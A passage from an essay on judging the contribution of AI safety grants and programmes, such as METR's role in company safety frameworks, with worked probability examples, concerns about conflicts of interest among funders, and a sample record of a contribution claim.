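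If METR helped bring about the original pledge, that remains true after Anthropic abandoned it. But a funder who reads about the contribution in 2027 could easily assume the pledge is still in force. A contribution claim about a policy should therefore include the date someone last checked the outcome.

### Why the claims stop before the risk

For METR, publishing a framework was a step toward making a catastrophe less likely. The theory is roughly that companies then test their models and add protections they would otherwise have skipped, and that those protections prevent accidents and misuse.

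An evaluator can investigate the first step, for example by looking for a release that a company delayed because a model had crossed a threshold. The second step is harder to investigate, but incident reports and experiments on the protections can help. Nobody can see whether the risk of catastrophe has fallen, so contribution analysis has no observed change to start from for the last step.

It doesn't help much that no such catastrophe has happened. Suppose we think it equally likely that the risk is 1 per cent a year or 0.1 per cent a year. Ten years without a catastrophe favour the lower figure by

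(0.999 / 0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 1.09 to 1,

which raises our confidence in it from 50 per cent to about 52. Even a tenfold reduction in risk would be almost invisible in a decade of good luck. And if we could somehow establish that the risk had fallen, we would still need to find out why.

Many evaluations stop at an intermediate outcome without much harm. Someone who evaluates a vaccination campaign can count only the children vaccinated, because large trials have already shown that the vaccine prevents the disease. AI safety has no such trials for the step from a published framework, or a trained researcher, to a lower risk of catastrophe. People support that step with arguments from experiments on current models, experience in other industries and theories about future systems. Some of these arguments may be very good, but confirming the earlier steps does not test them.

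### Disputed theories and possible harm

People in the field disagree about those later steps. In the comments on one copy of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a reader guessed that half of those who start serious work on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If so, training many new researchers may achieve little. Another reader replied that very little of the impact of people in the field comes from their research. In that case, a programme that counts its alumni's publications misses most of their impact.

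They can also disagree about whether an outcome is good. One career story in the post is about a student who directed Harvard's AI safety group and then joined OpenAI. Someone who thinks safety-minded staff make a company more careful will count his move as a success, while someone who thinks talented staff mainly help the company build dangerous systems sooner will count it as a harm. The programmes that influenced him contributed to his career whichever view is right.

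Suppose a course adds 20 people to the field, and each has a 70 per cent chance of reducing the risk by some amount and a 30 per cent chance of increasing it by the same amount. The expected benefit is 20 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 8, the same as from eight people who are certain to reduce the risk by that amount. If the two chances are equal, the expected benefit is zero, even though the evaluator correctly reported that the course added 20 people.

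The companies' voluntary safety frameworks raise a similar worry. They may have reassured legislators that legislation could wait, or may have given them text to turn into law. An evaluator can test part of this by checking whether a bill's opponents cited the frameworks as a reason to reject it, and whether its supporters copied from them.

Coefficient Giving's grantmaker acknowledges in the post that efforts to expand the field can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make things worse. The grantmaker cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, as an example of a substantial negative. The grantmaker's best guess is still that the work has been very positive overall. Readers cannot check that guess if an evaluator collects only success stories.

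### A small field with shared funders

Neutral evaluators are hard to find in a field where so many people know each other. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Holton and Yagudin, is one of the few outside assessments of a training programme. They disclosed that both directors of their firm, Arb Research, had attended the programme and had friends in its community, but said that Holton investigated independently. The disclosure was commendable, but the organisers might have struggled to find knowledgeable evaluators without such ties.

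The same people can be participants, grantees and funders at different times. One supporter quoted in a Coefficient Giving post had received a career grant from Coefficient Giving, taken a fellowship at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, and later made grants to similar projects. The post also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research praising the kind of work its author's team funds. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Shlegeris knows the work well and may be right, but an evaluator should not count his praise as outside confirmation.

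Officials and company staff may be less independent as sources than they seem. GovAI (2025) reports that alumni of its programmes joined Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other organisations, that year. An evaluator who interviews a company employee, a Senate aide and a civil servant about an AI safety campaign may be speaking to three graduates of the same fellowship. Blinded interviews would help little in so small a group.

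Donors can also count the same evidence twice. In a discussion about fundraising, 80,000 Hours listed Open Philanthropy's survey among the assessments of its impact. If another donor finds that 80,000 Hours has cited the survey and that Open Philanthropy has funded 80,000 Hours partly because of it, the citation and the grant together are only one piece of evidence.

Some people have less reason to be generous in giving credit. Rejected applicants who entered the field anyway could say how they did it without the programme. Hiring managers could say whether a fellowship affected their decisions. For the frameworks, the best witnesses might be company staff who opposed publishing one and lost the argument.

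### What the next grant requires

A funder might object that this effort addresses the wrong question. To decide where to send the next million dollars, the funder needs to estimate the effect of additional money. A finding that a 2023 grant contributed to something doesn't provide that estimate.

The objection is correct. As with the training in the town with 100 jobs, even an accurate estimate of a past grant's effect is a guide to the next grant's effect only if conditions stay similar. A course might add 20 people to the field for $400,000, but a second $400,000 might add only four if most of the extra students would otherwise have taken a different course.

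Other funders are also increasing their giving. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that Longview Philanthropy will give $350 million in 2026, up from $60 million, and that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million, up from nothing. In 2022, many projects would probably have struggled to find another funder. If several are available now, a grant of the same size to the same organisation may have a smaller effect.

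The pace of grantmaking also leaves little time for careful study. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and expanding the field in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, whereas the contribution analysis of a single college post in Norwich took months.

So funders have to forecast. Coefficient Giving estimated about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar for a set of grants to career programmes, many of them outside AI safety. It called the numbers "early and uncertain", and found that applicants varied widely in how they monitored their results. A forecast like this addresses the right question, but it is only as reliable as its assumptions about what programmes achieve. A contribution claim can help to test those assumptions.

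For example, 21 of the MATS alumni said that a reference from their mentor had helped them. A funder can be more confident in a forecast that depends on such references if hiring managers confirm this, but should lower its estimate if the managers say they never read the references.

Companies were willing to publish frameworks, but Anthropic gave up a demanding promise when it was worried about falling behind its competitors. A funder considering a new project to get voluntary promises from companies should probably expect the less demanding ones to last longer, though a single case is weak evidence.

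Past results can also show that a forecast was too optimistic. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsored videos, and the early results mostly met its expectations. In 2025 it analysed the impact of this marketing and concluded that it wasn't attracting promising people as cheaply as hoped. 80,000 Hours cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

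### A record for a contribution claim

A funder could keep a one-page record of each claim, so whoever plans the next grant can see what the claim covers and where it is weak. The record below is for METR and the safety frameworks. The confidence levels are judgements based on public documents, and interviews could change them considerably.

| Item | Entry for the safety frameworks |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by March 2025. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. |
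| Role | METR, then called ARC Evals, defined the idea, discussed it with several parties before publishing it in September 2023, and later offered companies advice and example drafts. |
| Rivals | Anthropic developed the idea itself and others copied it; companies wanted to avoid stricter rules; governments at Seoul caused most of the spread. |
| Evidence | For: the private consultations, and the name that METR and Anthropic both used. Against a large role: publication sped up after Seoul. |
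| Outside confirmation | Weak. A glossary entry credits ARC Evals with the proposal, but no company or government official has confirmed METR's influence. |
| Confidence | About 85 per cent that METR contributed to at least one of the first three policies. About 25 per cent that most of the twelve companies would have had no framework by March 2025 without it. |
| What remains unknown | Who first suggested the idea; what the drafters at Seoul had read; how many frameworks changed a company's decisions; whether voluntary policies delayed stricter laws; whether any of this lowered the risk of catastrophe. |
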